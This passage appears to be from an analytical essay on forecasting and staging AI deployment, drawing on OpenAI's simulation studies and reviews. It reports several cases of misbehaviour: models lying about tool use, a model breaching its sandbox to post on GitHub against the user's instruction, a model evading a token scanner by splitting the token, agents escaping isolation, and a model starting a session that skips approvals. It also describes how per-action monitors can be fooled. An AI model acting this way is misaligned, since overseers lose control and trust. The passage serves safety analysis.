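The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast.

The simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. OpenAI points out that the simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But assuming no change is bound to do badly on those rates, and a developer learns which they are only after release. Before release, the developer would have seen eight forecasts that differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least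 that factor. Five of those rates moved in the forecast direction and three in the opposite direction. OpenAI got its better results on direction by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, which cancels errors common to both.

The forecasts' advantage over the hard prompts in predicting rates is also uncertain. The forecasts made before release were closer than the hard-prompt estimates for seven of nine kinds of behaviour, but chance could explain the difference (*p* = 0.13). The April forecasts were closer for eight. After OpenAI corrected an error that had weakened the hard-prompt estimates, the count fell to six (*p* = 0.047). OpenAI advises against treating this last result as confirmation, because it made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

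### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation's software does not match the real product. To separate these, OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that began with GPT-5.4. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two factors:

*r*(*X* → *Y*)/*r*(*X*) = [*r*(*X* → *Y*)/*r*(*X* → *X*)] × [*r*(*X* → *X*)/*r*(*X*)].

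The first factor on the right measures the change in conversations, and the second measures the mismatch in software. The change in conversations never caused an error of more than about 2.5-fold, so the software mismatch must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold miss. OpenAI suspects the main cause was that it generated replies with a different system from the one that serves customers. It says it has since fixed this.

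This is encouraging for developers, because they can fix a poor copy of the product more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the mix of conversations probably changed little between two releases of ChatGPT. It may change much more when a developer lifts a restriction, and that change may become the larger source of error.

Rates of misbehaviour also change after release. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI found that the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next, though updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this. A company that checks a forecast against only the first two weeks of use could therefore get a different result from one that checks it against three months.

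The study also tested whether a simulation would reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. Before release, the automated search would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, but this is only one case and the fault was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the search found nothing new in real use. It covered about 700,000 conversations, so this result rules out new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about 3 in 100,000, provided that the search detects anything that occurs at least ten times.

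### Test awareness, tools and public data

Replayed conversations look much less like tests than conventional evaluations do. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work by whether they came from an evaluation. The share classified as evaluations was 5.4% for real conversations, 5.1% for replayed ones and at least 98.9% for each group of conventional evaluations. GPT-5.2's reasoning contained mentions of possible oversight or grading in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones. In conventional evaluations, the figure ranged from 0.8% to 76%.

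These results support using real conversations, but GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. In a forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversation, and the change of style partway through might be a clue that the conversation is a test.

Agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on files, servers and earlier commands. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm the forecast is about. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of its staff working with Codex, its coding agent. That model had access to the original record, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

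GPT-5.4 then judged which continuation was real and which was simulated. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own past work, its rates of misbehaviour were also similar to the real ones. These results show that the simulated tools were realistic, which is necessary, but not that the method can forecast how a new agent will behave.

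Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's private conversations, so the study also tested forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, these forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons. An auditor could use WildChat for a rough check on a chatbot, but such old conversations contain little evidence about agents.

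### What the forecasts support

The main study left out business accounts, Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and the API through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. It still provides good evidence that results can transfer between successive deployments of one consumer product, usually to within a factor of two to five. A company that can tolerate 100 cases per 100,000 replies should therefore be uneasy about a forecast of 50, because the actual rate could exceed 100.

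OpenAI changed the model within the same product, whereas the company with the maintenance agent wants to keep its model and change the conditions it works under. If the agent has never been able to email customers, the company has no record of an angry customer's reply from which to start a replay. OpenAI warns that its results are not evidence of robustness to "any step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden additions to what a model can do.

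Simulation will also usually miss very rare failures. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI suggests sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but that works only for risks that past conversations can trigger.

The record of checked forecasts is also selective, because only released models produce real-use rates. Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped one release. If a company drops a model because it looked dangerous in simulation, nobody learns whether the simulation was right.

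### Learning from limited use

A developer planning a step unlike anything in past use can try it with a few people and watch closely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes a good case for this. The company gave some of its staff a model built to work alone for long periods, and the model did things that earlier tests had not revealed. In one task, the user told the model to post results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the task's published instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted on GitHub, a step on which earlier models had given up.

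In another task, a scanner detected an access token, a kind of password, and blocked the model. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them when the program ran. Each step looked harmless to a system that checked actions one at a time.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs and added a monitor that evaluates whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention.

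Limited use clearly exposed faults that the tests had missed. The evidence that OpenAI fixed them is weaker, because the company gives no rates and the replays came from the same incidents it had used to guide the repairs. The weeks without incidents also cover only use by staff. The Hugging Face hack happened in early July, during a security evaluation.

### Reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes three stages: research, staff use and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. During staff use, the model can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on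 software that checks its actions.

The move to staff use therefore removes isolation, the main protection of the research stage. A lack of incidents during research may show only that the isolation worked. In its review, OpenAI tries to fill this gap by testing whether the model gets round restrictions and by replaying past Codex work. The replays are more relevant than sandbox results, but they come from staff who were using earlier models.

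On 20 September 2026, an agent in training broke out of its isolation by using a fault in the network's address system to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. 日本時事新聞 reports that a central control can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That will help, but most of the September delay came after a person had started investigating, and the new control does not shorten the time people take to decide to use it.

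This was OpenAI's second pause in two months. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the first, in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The pauses show that OpenAI will stop work after it notices a failure. They are weaker evidence of how it would respond to a forecast of failure before anything had gone wrong.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Evidence about Mythos comes from approved users, and evidence about Fable comes from the public with the safeguards in place, so neither shows what the public would do without them. The requests that Fable blocks give some indication of how many people would try to misuse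 the model.

The restricted stage of a release can be short. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released the first Fable less than three months after judging existing safeguards inadequate and limiting the model to a handful of organizations. The case for that release had to rest mostly on tests of the new safeguards, because a few approved organizations could provide little evidence about how the public would attack them.

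### What a stage can miss

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks in one stage without serious harm. By the zero-failure rule, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 serious harms in the next million tasks. Confidence bootstrapping can use a safe period to justify a longer one, but only while the system and its use stay the same. AI developers often change both between stages.

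Some harms take time to appear. If a service starts with 1,000 users and doubles every month, a harm that takes three months to come to light will be noticed only when the service has 8,000 users. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a minimum test period before staff can use a new model. It would start at ten days and might need to rise, possibly to 90, because problems that involve memory, long tasks or many agents are harder to bring out quickly. A fixed minimum would at least stop competition from shortening the test period, but it would not ensure that developers test for the right problems.

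A review also cannot undo everything that happened in a stage. OpenAI quickly closed a GitHub post that its model had made without authorization, but other people had already copied the method, and several later entries in the same public contest credited it. The method was a harmless way to train a small model faster, but a leaked password or customer list would have been just as hard to take back.

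The people who use a model in an early stage can also differ from those who use it later. Staff and approved customers rarely try to make a model cause harm, but some members of the public will. More use by staff adds almost no evidence about those people, so the developer needs experts to attack the system before release and a way to withdraw access afterwards.

Staged release is most useful for faults that are fairly common, quick to appear and reversible. Engine shutdowns on twin-engine airliners had most of these features, which helps explain why regulators could rely on them. If a harm is rare, slow or permanent, a stage without incidents should be treated as weak evidence of safety.

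### When users lift the restriction themselves

A developer can review each stage only if it controls when the stage begins. With coding agents, users often make that decision, as in the quarter of Claude Code sessions that skipped permission checks. Others keep the checks but pay less attention to them. The paid testers in Anthropic's study blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% later.

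By the formula for supervised tests, that decline would increase harm by only about 14%, because the testers were already missing most of the commands. Harm would increase much more if a more careful reviewer grew equally careless. Neither figure shows how one person's habits change over months of use, since the first counts sessions and the second covers a single sitting.

Sessions in which users skip approval may not predict how safely an agent would act with full autonomy, because users choose which tasks to leave unchecked. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error on 0.1% of routine tasks and 1% of unfamiliar ones, and users skip approval only for routine work. The dangerous error rate in those sessions will be 0.1%. If the developer then removes approval for everyone, and half of all tasks are unfamiliar, the rate will be 0.55%, more than five times as high.

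Agents can loosen their own supervision too. When OpenAI replayed earlier tasks to test its new safeguards, the long-running model started a second Codex session with a setting that skips approvals, although the task didn't require this. The safeguards missed it, and OpenAI classed it as a minor incident. The incident still means the setting a user chose may not be the one that applied, so the developer has to log what the software actually allowed.

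### What a review needs to record

A useful review makes predictions that results from the next stage could prove wrong. The table uses invented numbers to show what the company might write down before it stops requiring an employee to approve the maintenance agent's actions.

| What to record | Entry for the maintenance agent |
|---|---|
| Exact system | A fingerprint of the model's weights, its instructions and its list of tools |
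| What the restriction has been doing | Of 5,000 tasks, 12 would have caused damage if the employee had not stepped in |
| Experience so far | Number of tasks by type, by user and by the approval setting in force |
| Forecast | 2.4 damaging errors per 1,000 tasks, or up to 12 if the forecast is wrong by a factor of five |
| Bridge assumption | The live database responds as the copy did, and the task mix stays the same |
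| Delay and reversal | A bad backup can go unnoticed for a month, so the stage lasts two months and the old backups stay |
| Stopping rule | Approval returns after any permanent loss, or if errors exceed 5 per 1,000, and the engineer on duty can order it |

The company has to set the grading instructions when it makes the forecast, or it could later decide that an awkward incident doesn't count. The forecast's possible error also matters. Here the central figure is below the stopping level but the upper figure is well above it, so the company should begin with tasks where it can repair any damage.

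Proposals for AI companies already include some of these entries. annawang proposes that developers file a fingerprint of each model with an auditor before the waiting period starts, so that they can't test one version and use another. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with guidelines that cover safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations.

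A company that grades its own forecasts has an interest in the outcome. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend that outside evaluators work continuously inside AI companies, with access like an employee's, and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The evaluators would examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what permissions those agents have, and how well aligned the models are.

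*Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that OpenAI began in November 2026 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. The limits matter most for the entries about past experience and near misses, because an assessor can check those only by seeing logs that the company did not select.
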